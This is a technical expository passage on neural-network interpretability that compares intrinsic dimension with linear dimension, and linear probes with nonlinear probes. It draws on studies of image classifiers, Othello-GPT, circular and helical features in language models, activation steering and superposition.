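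This rule doesn't hold for measures that give less weight to narrow directions, such as the participation ratio. A flat Gaussian cloud with variances of 1 and 0.1 along its two axes has an ID of 2 but a participation ratio of only 1.2. A participation ratio below the ID therefore isn't evidence of an error, and one close to the ID doesn't prove that the activations are flat.

### The gap in image networks

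Ansuini and colleagues made this comparison on their image classifiers. They ran PCA on the correlations between units, which gives every unit the same weight, and found similar results with the raw covariances. The eigenvalues declined smoothly, with no sudden drop to indicate the dimension of a flat subspace. The researchers therefore counted the components needed to explain 90 per cent of the variance, a measure they acknowledged was ad hoc. This count was 10 to 100 times the TwoNN estimate of intrinsic dimension. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, it was about 200, and the intrinsic dimension was about 18.

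The figure of 200 probably depends on the number of images. The representations of 450 images can vary in at most 449 directions, however many dimensions the layer has, so a larger sample could well raise the figure and widen the gap.

The gap also appeared without training. In a randomly initialised VGG-16, the linear count changed across layers much as it did in the trained network, while the ID stayed low throughout. Ansuini and colleagues attribute the low ID to the input, which already has a low ID that random layers roughly preserve. Of the two measures, only the ID distinguished the trained network from the untrained one. A gap in a trained layer may therefore come from the photographs and the architecture, so an untrained copy of the network is a useful baseline here too.

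A gap between linear and intrinsic dimension can also arise without any curvature. In the example with 1,000 unequal variances, the cloud could be a flat Gaussian, with a 90 per cent count of 473. On a few hundred samples, TwoNN would probably give no more than a few tens, a tenfold gap or more, partly because it underestimates high dimensions and partly because many of the directions are narrower than the distance between neighbours.

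To test whether unequal variances explain the gap between linear and intrinsic dimension, Ansuini and colleagues generated Gaussian data with the same covariance as the last hidden layer of VGG-16. PCA gives the same result for both data sets, and TwoNN would also give similar estimates if unequal variances explained the gap. For the real activations, the TwoNN estimate was low and stable as the sample grew. For the Gaussian data, it was much higher and kept rising with sample size. They describe the difference as two orders of magnitude, which may be an overstatement. The axis of their plot is labelled only at 10 and 100, and a difference that large would put the Gaussian ID at about 1,800, far more than TwoNN normally returns from samples of this size. Even a tenfold difference would show that unequal variances don't explain the gap.

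The same control works on the circle example. A Gaussian cloud with the same covariance as the inputs fills the plane and has an ID of 2, while the circle has an ID of 1. For a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance as the activations, TwoNN on 1,000 points would give an ID between 3 and 4. The estimate would approach 4 as the sample grew dense enough to resolve the narrowest direction.

The control shows that the activations are not a Gaussian cloud, but they could differ from one without being curved. For example, a data set could have 100 classes whose centres lie at equal distances along 100 perpendicular axes, with each class forming a tiny flat disc around its centre. The 90 per cent count would be 90, since it mostly measures how the centres are arranged. The ID would be 2, since each point's nearest neighbours are in its own disc. Gaussian data with the same covariance would have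 a far higher ID, so this data set would pass the test even though nothing in it is curved. Such clusters are most likely in a batch of mixed categories, but a single category can also contain them, for instance if many photographs of an animal show the same pose.

Sparse features could also explain the gap, and they are a bigger problem for using it as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis. If each feature has its own direction and each input has only a few features, all inputs with the same features lie on one flat, low-dimensional piece. Together, the pieces can span hundreds of directions. With enough inputs on each piece, TwoNN would estimate the low dimension of each piece and PCA the high dimension of all the pieces together, even though the layer satisfies the hypothesis exactly.

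A more direct test of curvature is to run PCA separately on small neighbourhoods and compare the directions it finds. On the circle, each neighbourhood has one main direction, which turns by 40 degrees between the points at 60° and 100°. Within one of the discs, the directions would be the same everywhere. But each neighbourhood needs more points than the ID, all close together, so a layer with an ID of 18 requires a great many samples.

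### Meaning and surface form in language models

Intrinsic and linear dimension can move in opposite directions in language models. Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, generated 17-word sentences from a template with 12 slots for words such as nationalities, jobs or animals, with 50 possible words per slot. They filled every slot independently in one data set, and in the others they tied neighbouring slots together in groups of two, three or four, so that the first word of a group determined the rest. This left 6, 4 or 3 free choices per sentence instead of 12, without changing how often each word occurred. They also made a copy of each data set with the words in every sentence shuffled, which destroys the sentence's meaning but keeps its vocabulary.

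They ran samples of 10,000 sentences through nine language models, including seven sizes of Pythia, and recorded the residual stream at the last token. The ID, estimated with TwoNN, was in the tens, while the 99 per cent count was in the thousands for larger models. The 99 per cent count grew in proportion to model width, but the ID hardly changed. Some of that growth may come from the high threshold, which includes many directions with little variance, and wider models have room for more of them.

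Both measures were higher for data sets with more free choices. Shuffling the words raised the linear dimension but sharply lowered the ID. Lee and colleagues then measured the complexity of each data set's wording by its size after compression with gzip, a standard file compressor. In seven of the nine models, the rank correlation between this size and the linear dimension was at least 0.86. For the ID, the correlations ranged from −0.36 to 0.05, and none was significant. Lee and colleagues conclude that linear dimension reflects the surface form of the text and ID reflects its meaning.

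The timing of the collapse during training is good evidence for the second half of this conclusion. Early in training, shuffled text with more free choices had a clearly higher ID than shuffled text with fewer. This difference largely disappeared around step 1,000, when the models also began to improve on tests of language understanding. The linear dimension showed no such change.

The lack of correlation between the ID and gzip-compressed size doesn't mean that the ID is unaffected by surface form, because two opposite effects can cancel out. More free choices raised both the compressed size and the ID, while shuffling raised the size and lowered the ID. Lee and colleagues also point out that shuffled text is unlike anything the models saw in training. A model may therefore process it differently for reasons that have little to do with meaning.

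The ID also doesn't count the free choices in a sentence. For ordinary word order, the difference in ID between the data sets with 12 and 3 free choices settled at around 25, although they differ by only 9 free choices. One reason is that a choice among 50 words is not a continuous coordinate. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that sentences are separate points and treat the ID as if they had come from a continuous surface. The two data sets also have very different kinds of neighbours. With 3 free choices, only 125,000 sentences are possible, and a sample of 10,000 contains about twelve that differ from a given sentence in one choice. With 12 free choices, the best match in the sample typically shares only three or four of the 12 words.

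Lee and colleagues also computed the participation ratio but did not interpret it, because for ordinary text it was lower than the ID. They note that the corresponding number of directions held only 60 to 80 per cent of the variance. A participation ratio below the ID needs no special explanation, since even the flat cloud has an ID of 2 and a participation ratio of 1.2.

### Circles and helices for single concepts

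The comparison is easier to interpret for a single concept, because one can look at its shape directly. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to search for such shapes in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped similar dictionary directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and examined the result. In GPT-2, they found the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle. The circle usually appeared in the second and third principal directions. The first principal direction measured intensity, so the full shape was closer to a cone.

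Engels and colleagues needed a criterion for a truly two-dimensional feature, since any two unrelated features together also span a plane. Under their definition, a feature is reducible if some rotation splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be an example of independent parts. A circle is irreducible because its coordinates x and y are uncorrelated but not independent: x = 1 forces y to be 0. This dependence lowers the ID from 2 to 1, but PCA cannot detect it because PCA uses only correlations. Real features are never perfectly irreducible, so the team scored how irreducible each one is. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, the three circles ranked 9th, 28th and 15th.

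To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On the equivalent questions about months, they scored 125 and 143 out of 144. The researchers then moved the activation at the day's token to the point on the circle for another day and set everything outside the plane of the circle to its average. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector. When they tried points all over the plane, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

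GPT-2 has neat circles but got only 8 of the 49 questions about days right, so a model can contain a circle that it cannot use for this task. Later work by Feucht and colleagues suggests that Llama answers questions about cyclic concepts with ordinary base-10 addition.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers as a generalised helix. A simple helix combines a straight axis, along which a number's size increases, with a circle on which its position repeats at regular intervals, such as every ten numbers. This curve has an ID of 1 but spans three linear dimensions, and each additional circle with a different period adds two more. Interventions on the helix strongly affected addition and subtraction, and affected multiplication, integer division and modular arithmetic to some extent. Lee,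 Canby and colleagues' survey of the linear representation hypothesis lists another spiral, for the chemical elements, in a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add two numbers by combining their helices in what they call the Clock algorithm. For one circle, if the two numbers have angles α and β, the angle of the sum is α + β, and its first coordinate is

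cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

This formula multiplies coordinates of one number by coordinates of the other, which no affine map can do. The four coordinates may be perfectly readable with a linear map, but combining them this way takes a nonlinear computation.

### Steering along a curve

If a model represents a concept along a curve, steering in a straight line should move its activations through regions they never naturally occupy. If the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, the midpoint between two neighbouring days is 90 per cent of the radius from the centre, but the midpoint between Thursday and Sunday is only 22 per cent of the radius from the centre, far from any day.

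In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with simple questions about days, months, letters and ages. They averaged the activations at layer 28 for each correct answer, such as Wednesday, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve through the model's output probabilities for the same answers. Then they moved the activations from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the first curve or in a straight line, and measured how far the outputs strayed from the second curve.

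Probability passed from each day to the next in order along the curve, but jumped between non-adjacent days along the straight line. Near the middle of the line, unrelated words together sometimes received more probability than any single answer. The table gives the average deviation from the curve of natural outputs, and the correlation between distances in activation space and distances along that curve.

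| Task | Deviation, curve | Deviation, straight line | Correlation, curve | Correlation, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Part of this advantage comes from how the comparison is set up. A curve from Monday to Thursday passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, where the model naturally gives those answers, while the straight line is drawn using only its two endpoints. A fairer comparison would use a path of straight segments through the same averages. If that path did as well as the smooth curve, the benefit would come from passing through the right points in the right order, and the shape of the curve between them would hardly matter.

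A second experiment partly avoids this problem. Wurgaft and colleagues started from a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce those outputs. The search did not use the fitted activation curve, yet the activations it found lay closer to that curve than to a straight line. The curve accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in the path for days and 47 per cent for ages, compared with 42 and 24 per cent for the line.

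The toy-car result that Goodfire described comes from the same research. Distances along the activation curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the output curve, while straight-line distances had a correlation of only 0.06, because the curve folds back on itself and puts distant car positions close together. But Wurgaft and colleagues computed the "outputs" from how close an activation was to the average activation for each position, so the two curves were bound to agree fairly well, and the predicted pictures of the car are better evidence.

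Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found that steering a model along a straight line can change the spread of its predictions as well as their mean. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution. As the mean varied from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations traced a curve. Sarfati and colleagues then steered the model from a mean of 300 towards 700. Halfway along the straight line, the predictions had a mean of 500, as intended, but were spread much too widely. When the steering followed the curve, the mean also moved to 500, but the spread stayed near 100. Neither checking only the mean nor using a linear probe would have revealed the problem, since linear classifiers could tell the nine means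 tested apart with 87 to 99 per cent accuracy, depending on the layer.

### A continuous circle or seven points

A smooth curve through seven averages, one for each day of the week, doesn't show whether the model uses the parts of the curve between them. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, and concluded that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle.

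Gupta and colleagues first repeated the steering at layer 2 instead of layer 28. Equal steps around the circle now changed the output very little near each day and rapidly in between. The smooth transitions that Wurgaft and colleagues saw appeared only with late steering, when few layers remained to sharpen the differences. The model was also least sensitive to small changes in the activations near the seven days. Earlier research had found that low sensitivity is typical of naturally occurring activations, but Gupta and colleagues caution that this link is not firmly established. They also found that the output scores for the names of the days account for much, but not all, of the pattern.

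Gupta and colleagues then tested whether times of day fill the gaps between days on the circle. Engels and colleagues had found that adding "very early" or "very late" to a day moved its activation towards the previous or the next day, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts, but for clock times they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the time that the model predicted for an event by about a minute at most. An equally large move in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours, which suggests that the model represents the time of day outside that plane.

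The gaps between the days also remained empty when sentences expressed uncertainty about the day. With sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations stayed close to the angle of one of the two days and moved towards the centre as the sentence became less certain.

If the days are seven clusters, TwoNN measures only the variation among mentions of the same day. The ID could then easily exceed the linear dimension, and comparing the two would not reveal a circle. This finding may not extend to concepts that, unlike days, vary continuously, such as the position of a car or the mean of a distribution. Gupta and colleagues leave these to future work.

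### Whether a circle in a plane is nonlinear

In a footnote, Engels and colleagues call their circles linear in the sense that a flat subspace of few dimensions contains them, and nonlinear in the sense that this subspace has more than one dimension. Their title refers to the second sense.

Much of what a model might do with a circle is linear. A linear map can read off both coordinates, and a linear classifier can pick out each day because a straight line can cut off any single arc. Moving every day to the next is also linear, because it is a rotation, which is multiplication by a matrix. But the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Tuesday to Wednesday, so an ordinary steering vector, which adds the same vector to every point, cannot move every day to the next. A linear function also cannot recover the angle, or a property like xy > 0 that holds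 on two opposite quarters of the circle.

Olah thinks the more important question is whether features add, and the days of the week largely do. Gupta and colleagues took about 33,000 short web page excerpts, each ending in the name of a day, and replaced that day with each of the other six. The preceding text shifted all seven activations by roughly the same vector, leaving their arrangement largely intact. Subtracting this shared shift reduced the scatter among mentions of the same day from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius.

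The number-list experiment is a harder case. Sarfati and colleagues tried to rebuild the activations for every combination of mean and standard deviation by adding one curve for the mean to another for the standard deviation, and this did not work. That looks like a failure of addition, but the choice of features may be to blame. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the log-probability of a number x is, up to a constant,

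(μ/σ²)x − (1/σ²)x²/2.

Two quantities enter this sum separately, μ/σ² and 1/σ². A model that added one feature for each would fail a test based on μ and σ, much as the Othello network did poorly when researchers labelled the discs by colour.

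## Linear and nonlinear probes

Estimates of dimension describe a whole cloud of activations, regardless of what the network uses them for, while a probe tests for one property. To find out whether a layer represents a property nonlinearly, a researcher trains a linear and a nonlinear probe on the same activations and compares their performance. The difference is hard to interpret, because the nonlinear probe can succeed either by decoding a property the layer already represents or by computing it from other information in the activations.

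### Training a linear probe

Suppose the property has D possible values, such as the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. From an activation vector h, a linear probe computes D scores, s = Wh + b, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ).

Training adjusts W and b to minimise the cross-entropy, the average of −ln p for the correct value, and leaves the network unchanged. This loss is convex in W and b, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. The result therefore depends on the activations and hardly at all on randomness in training, unlike the result for a nonlinear probe. For a numerical property, the usual probe is least-squares regression, often with a penalty on large weights.

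*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) proposed probes as a general tool for monitoring networks. In one experiment, Alain and Bengio put a probe after each of the 16 residual blocks of ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and trained each one to predict the image's class. They first pooled each channel to a single number because whole layers are too large to probe. Error on validation images fell from 0.99 for a probe on the raw image to 0.94 after the first block and 0.31 after the last.

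| Blocks | Channels | Probe error, first to last block |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 256 | 0.94 to 0.88 |
| 4–7 | 512 | 0.87 to 0.76 |
| 8–13 | 1,024 | 0.77 to 0.51 |
| 14–16 | 2,048 | 0.41 to 0.31 |

The probes' error fell at every block except the eighth, where it rose by 0.01. Because the network's own classifier is linear, training directly rewards separating the classes with flat boundaries only at the last layer, and the gradual improvement before it is a by-product. The later probes also had more channels, which could explain part of the fall but not most of it, because the error dropped from 0.77 to 0.51 over six blocks with the same number of channels and barely changed the first two times the number of channels doubled.

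### Why later layers are easier to read

The improvement may seem odd, because a later layer of such a network can't contain more information about the image than an earlier one. Each block computes its output from the previous block's output alone. Anything one can work out from a later layer, one can also work out from an earlier layer by running the blocks in between. In information theory, this is the data processing inequality. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

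I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I is the mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another.

A probe with unlimited flexibility and data would therefore never do better at a later layer than at an earlier one, but a linear probe can, because its performance depends on the form of the information as well as the amount. Alain and Bengio compare a picture of a lion with a printout of the bytes in an image file. The printout contains more information, but a person would recognize the danger in time only from the picture.

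In the circle example, the layer makes xy > 0 linearly readable without adding or removing information, since u = h₁ − h₂ and v = h₃ − h₄ recover the input exactly. A layer can have this effect without training. When Alain and Bengio probed an untrained convolutional network on the MNIST digits, the test error fell from 8 to 2 per cent across its random layers, and the first ReLU made the largest difference.

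### The gap between two probes

The nonlinear probe is usually an MLP with one or two hidden layers, and the gap is its accuracy minus the linear probe's. *PoolBench* (2026), a benchmark of ways to combine a language model's activations across a text, uses the gap as a routine check. It flags a concept as nonlinear if the MLP's AUC is more than 0.03 higher than the linear probe's. The AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

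In the circle example, a linear probe on the inputs draws a straight line that cuts the circle into two arcs, and it predicts xy > 0 on one of them. In fact, xy > 0 on two opposite quarters of the circle. The line x + y = 1 cuts off exactly one of these quarters, so the probe is wrong only on the other and its accuracy is 75 per cent. No line does better, because extending the arc to the other quarter would also include a whole quarter where xy < 0.

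Standard training doesn't find this line. Replacing (x, y) with (−x, −y) doesn't change whether xy > 0, so reversing the sign of the probe's weights leaves the loss unchanged. Because the loss is convex, the average of the two sets of weights, which is zero, is at least as good as either. With points spread evenly around the circle, the trained probe therefore gives every point a probability of one half, and its accuracy is 50 per cent. By the same symmetry, every linear score has an AUC of exactly 0.5, including the one that reaches 75 per cent accuracy with a well-chosen threshold. A reported gap between linear and nonlinear probes therefore depends on how the researcher trained and scored the linear probe.

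A quadratic probe is a linear probe that also takes x², xy and y² as inputs. It reaches 100 per cent accuracy by putting all its weight on xy.

After the ReLU layer, a linear probe does equally well, because h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ equals |u| − |v|, which is positive exactly when xy > 0. At 30 degrees the sum is 0.97 − 0.26 = 0.71, and at 120 degrees it is 0.26 − 0.97 = −0.71.

| Activations | Best linear probe | Linear probe, standard training | Quadratic probe |
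|---|---|---|---|
| Circle inputs | 75% | 50% | 100% |
| After the ReLU layer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An MLP probe with four hidden ReLU units could also reach 100 per cent accuracy on the inputs by using the same weights as the layer. Because the probe would then do the layer's computation itself, its accuracy would show only that x and y determine the property, which we already knew, and not whether any earlier step had computed it.

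### A feature hidden from linear probes

Sometimes a gap does come from a nonlinear code. In 2026, BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, published a puzzle built around such a case. A small network takes a numerical summary of a short text and detects eight properties, such as whether the text mentions food, a colour or a country. In a hidden layer of 64 units, linear probes had an AUC of at least 0.995 for seven of the properties. For the eighth, whether the text mentions a country, the linear probe's AUC was 0.487 and the MLP probe's was 0.987.

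One solver first checked whether "country" was a logical combination of two other properties, such as food XOR person. None of the 63 combinations matched it on more than 51.2 per cent of texts. A quadratic probe on the main directions of the activations then reached an AUC of 0.97, and its coefficients showed that nearly all the signal lay along a single axis, close to the direction for food. Texts about food lie toward one end of this axis and other texts toward the opposite end. Texts that mention a country lie near the middle, while those that mention none lie far out in either direction. The squared position along the food direction alone predicted "country" with an AUC of 0.976. All four combinations of food and country were about equally common, so the network was storing two unrelated properties on one axis.

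The linear probe fails here, as it did on the circle, because reversing the sign of the position leaves the answer unchanged. The solver also trained a new network with a penalty for letting a linear classifier detect countries. The linear probe's AUC stayed at 0.52, while an MLP's reached 0.97. A linear probe's poor performance is therefore weak evidence that a property is absent. We can't infer from these cases how often ordinary training produces such codes, because people created them deliberately.

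### Othello-GPT

The best-known gap between linear and nonlinear probes appeared in a network trained on Othello, a board game in which players trap and flip each other's discs. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained an eight-layer GPT on lists of moves, without showing it the board or the rules. After the network had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. Removing all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training data raised this to only 0.02 per cent, so the network had not simply memorised games.

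Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time at every layer, while the error of an MLP with one hidden layer was as low as 1.7 per cent. On an untrained copy of the network, the errors were about 27 to 29 per cent for the linear probes and 25 to 26 per cent for the MLPs. The MLPs could not accurately decode the board from the untrained network's arbitrary encoding of the moves, so training must have made the board much easier to decode. They also altered the trained network's activations until the MLP probe's output matched a different board, and the network's predicted moves changed to fit that board. They concluded that the network had a nonlinear representation of the board.

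Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes on the same network with different labels. The probes predicted whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Black moves on odd turns, so "mine" means black on odd turns and white on even ones.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy after the first layer | Highest accuracy |
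|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 74.8% | 75.0% |
| MLP | black, white, empty | 88.6% | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 94.8% | 99.6% |

A little algebra explains the table. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let p be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

c = pm.

This product is XOR in another form. If the network stores m and p along separate directions, no linear function of the two gives the colour, but an MLP can multiply them. The circle example has the same structure, since x and y share a sign when their product is positive.

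The formula also predicts the linear probe's approximate accuracy. Li and colleagues found that about 53 per cent of squares are empty. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would be right 53 + 47/2 ≈ 76 per cent of the time. Nanda and colleagues found 75 per cent accuracy for linear probes, and Li and colleagues found 77 to 80 per cent. On odd turns alone, p is constant and black is always "mine", so a linear probe should be able to distinguish black from white.

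The MLP probe therefore predicted the colours correctly, but it did the multiplication itself. Its success was evidence that the network tracked the board, but not that it did so nonlinearly.

Interventions support the new labels. Nanda and colleagues tried to flip the colour of one disc in each of 1,000 positions by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The network averaged 0.10 errors, against 0.12 with the earlier method based on the MLP probe and 2.72 with no intervention. Some attention heads also attended only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's, which suggests that the network itself uses these categories.

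In a transformer, the data processing inequality applies to all token positions together, but probes usually read just one. Attention can bring in information from the others, so the information at that position can increase with depth. In the same experiments, a linear probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8 per cent accuracy before the first attention step and 98.9 per cent after it, because the heads had copied in information about the players' earlier moves.

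A linear probe can accurately read information that the network doesn't use. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes on a one-layer Othello model were about as accurate as those on the first layer of larger models. But the one-layer model did not use the board when choosing moves, whereas a four-layer model did.

Nanda and colleagues doubt that there is always a fact about which labels are natural. Suppose a network that computes gravitational forces has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. Since the force depends on the squared distance, the second description fits the computation better. This suggests choosing labels based on how later layers use the neuron's value, although that requires knowing more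 about the network than a probe can measure.

### Limiting what the probe can compute

A flexible probe can perform part of the computation itself, so researchers have looked for ways to restrict it or measure its contribution. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proposes that an invertible affine change to the activations should not change which functions a given type of probe can compute. A layer's coordinates are partly arbitrary, so a probe's success shouldn't depend on them. Quadratic probes meet this condition because a quadratic function remains quadratic after an affine change of coordinates. MLPs of any fixed width also meet it, however, so the condition must be combined with a limit on probe size.

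Another approach is to run the same probe on data that no network has processed. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) used this control with CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. In CLIP's early layers, an MLP probe recovered more about spatial relations than a linear probe did, scoring up to 0.214. But the same MLP scored 0.218 on a bag of words, which records which words a caption contains but not their order. The early-layer gap therefore isn't evidence that CLIP encodes spatial relations nonlinearly. By the tenth layer the gap had disappeared and both probes did poorly, which suggests that the later layers had lost the information rather than made it harder to decode.

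The linear baseline also needs care. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) defines a "probe gap" between two ways of reading a middle layer. The linear baseline applies the model's own output matrix directly to the activations, while the nonlinear version first corrects them with a trained MLP. The paper treats a large gap as a sign of nonlinear encoding. But the gap would also be large if the layer stored a concept along a direction that the output matrix doesn't read. Training a linear correction on the same data as the MLP would separate the two cases.

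### The dispute over geographic location

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave Llama 2 the names of about 40,000 places around the world and trained probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations at the last token. They did the same for places in the United States and New York, and for the dates of historical figures, artworks and news headlines. On the world data set with the largest model, a linear probe reached an R² of 0.911 and an MLP with 256 hidden units reached 0.926. Across three model sizes and six data sets, the MLP did better in nine of the 18 comparisons and worse in the other nine, and its largest gain was 0.020. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as strong evidence that space and time are represented linearly, or can at least be decoded linearly.

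These results are less conclusive than they look. A ReLU MLP can reproduce any linear probe, because max(z, 0) − max(−z, 0) = z, so when it does worse than one, it was fitted poorly or generalised poorly. On the headlines in the smallest model, the MLP's R² was 0.467 and the linear probe's was 0.564. If such problems can lower the MLP's R² by almost 0.1, they could also hide a real nonlinear advantage in other comparisons. For the world's places, the MLP's R² was higher by 0.015 to 0.020 in all three models, which amounts to 13 to 19 per cent of the variance that the linear probe had left unexplained.

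Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, found a clear advantage for nonlinear probes and pointed out the disagreement. They predicted the locations of cities from the internal representations of two smaller language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. More complex probes consistently beat linear ones, especially on GPT-Neo, but adding layers beyond three helped little. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) also reports that nonlinear probes predict positions more accurately, in models trained on descriptions of how nearby places relate to each other.

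The studies differ in too many ways to say which is right in general. Chen and colleagues prompted for the latitude and longitude, averaged the activations over all tokens, searched for the best probe size, and measured errors as distances over the earth's surface. The nonlinear advantage may also be specific to smaller models.

The choice of labels could matter here as it did for Othello. Longitude jumps from 180 to −180 degrees in the middle of the Pacific. Suppose a model stored each place as a point on a globe, with three coordinates:

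(cos φ cos λ, cos φ sin λ, sin φ),

where φ is the latitude and λ the longitude. A linear probe could read all three coordinates perfectly, but getting the longitude from them takes an inverse tangent. An MLP trained to predict longitude would then have an advantage even though the model stored location in a linear form. Training linear probes on the three coordinates would be a cheap way to test this.

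A linear probe can predict latitude well even if the model doesn't store latitude. As Gurnee and Tegmark point out, the model might only have a separate yes-or-no feature for each country. A probe could add up these features, each weighted by its country's latitude, and place every city at the centre of its country. They tested this by leaving one country at a time out of the probe's training data. For each place, they measured error as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random guessing gives an error of 0.5. Leaving out the country raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164 in the largest model. The probes usually put the missing country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has spatial features of its own, and note that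 a hierarchy of regions that cross borders could produce the same result.

*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) used the same data to find curves that ordinary probes miss. It kept the probe linear but varied the target, searching for smooth functions of a work's release date that the probe could predict. In the middle of Llama 2 7B, it found several such functions, which together trace a curve through activation space. So release dates can lie along a curve even when a linear probe predicts them as well as a nonlinear one.

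### Features that add but need nonlinear decoding

A nonlinear probe can also have an advantage when the layer satisfies the linear representation hypothesis exactly, meaning that its activations are sums of feature directions. Garg and colleagues call this property "linear representation" and use "linear accessibility" for cases where a linear probe can also recover the features' strengths.

An example with two units and three features shows the difference. Suppose the features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½), each is either present or absent, and at most two are present at once. The third feature alone gives the activations (½, ½), which are halfway between (0, 0), where no feature is present, and (1, 1), where the first two are. A linear function's value at a midpoint is the average of its values at the ends, so no linear probe can be positive at (½, ½) and negative at both ends.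 The best linear probe classifies five of the seven combinations correctly. A nonlinear probe can classify all seven correctly because each gives different activations.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) calls this non-linear superposition and uses "linear superposition" only for features that a linear decoder can recover, although nothing in the layer is curved in either case.

When at most k of m possible features are present at once in a larger layer, the number of units needed is roughly proportional to k with nonlinear decoding and to k² with linear decoding, according to bounds from Garg and colleagues. One nonlinear method that works is to choose the combination of features with the smallest total strength among those that would produce the observed activations.

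The upper bound for linear decoding follows from adding up interference. If aᵢ is the direction of feature i and bᵢ its probe, the probe's output is

Σ zⱼ (bᵢ · aⱼ).

The term with j = i is the signal, and the others are interference. Suppose each probe is the same as its direction, all directions have length 1, and no two overlap by more than μ. With strengths between −1 and 1, the interference is at most kμ, so it stays within an error ε if μ is at most ε/k. Among m random directions in d dimensions, the largest overlap is about √(log m / d). Setting this equal to ε/k gives d on the order of k² log m / ε².

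The lower bound is harder to prove because a feature's probe may differ from its direction, and only the probe's overlap with the other features' directions has to be small. Garg and colleagues construct examples in which linear decoding works even though a feature's probe is almost perpendicular to that feature's direction. A probe's weights therefore need not match the direction along which the layer stores the feature, although the two must nearly coincide if both have lengths close to 1 and the permitted error is small. For features that are either present or absent, the lower bound also holds if the probe adds a constant and applies an increasing activation function such as ReLU to its output. Garg and colleagues leave probes with a hidden layer, the kind used in most comparisons, as an open question.

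These bounds require decoding to work for every combination of features, including those where all the interference has the same sign. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, requires only that decoding work with high probability for a given combination when the directions are random. Interference terms with random signs mostly cancel, so their sum grows in proportion to √k rather than k, and on the order of k log m units are enough for linear decoding.

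The difference is large in practice. For a million possible features with 20 present at once, an error tolerance of one half, no noise and a 1 per cent chance of failure, Vompa's formula gives about 3,100 units. The random construction behind Garg and colleagues' upper bound gives about 103,000, more than the width of any layer discussed so far.

Vompa's result is usually the more relevant one because a probe's accuracy is an average over a data set. The result implies that superposition alone need not produce a large gap between linear and nonlinear probes if features are sparse and their directions are close to random. Real directions are not entirely random. In Vompa's example, "Christmas" and "December" often occur together and can have similar directions. This overlap helps a linear probe in ordinary texts but can cause errors in a text about Christmas in July. If superposition causes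 a gap, the linear probe's errors should be concentrated in inputs with many features or unusual combinations of them. In the BlueDot puzzle, by contrast, the linear probe did no better than chance overall.

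## What a probe's accuracy does and does not show

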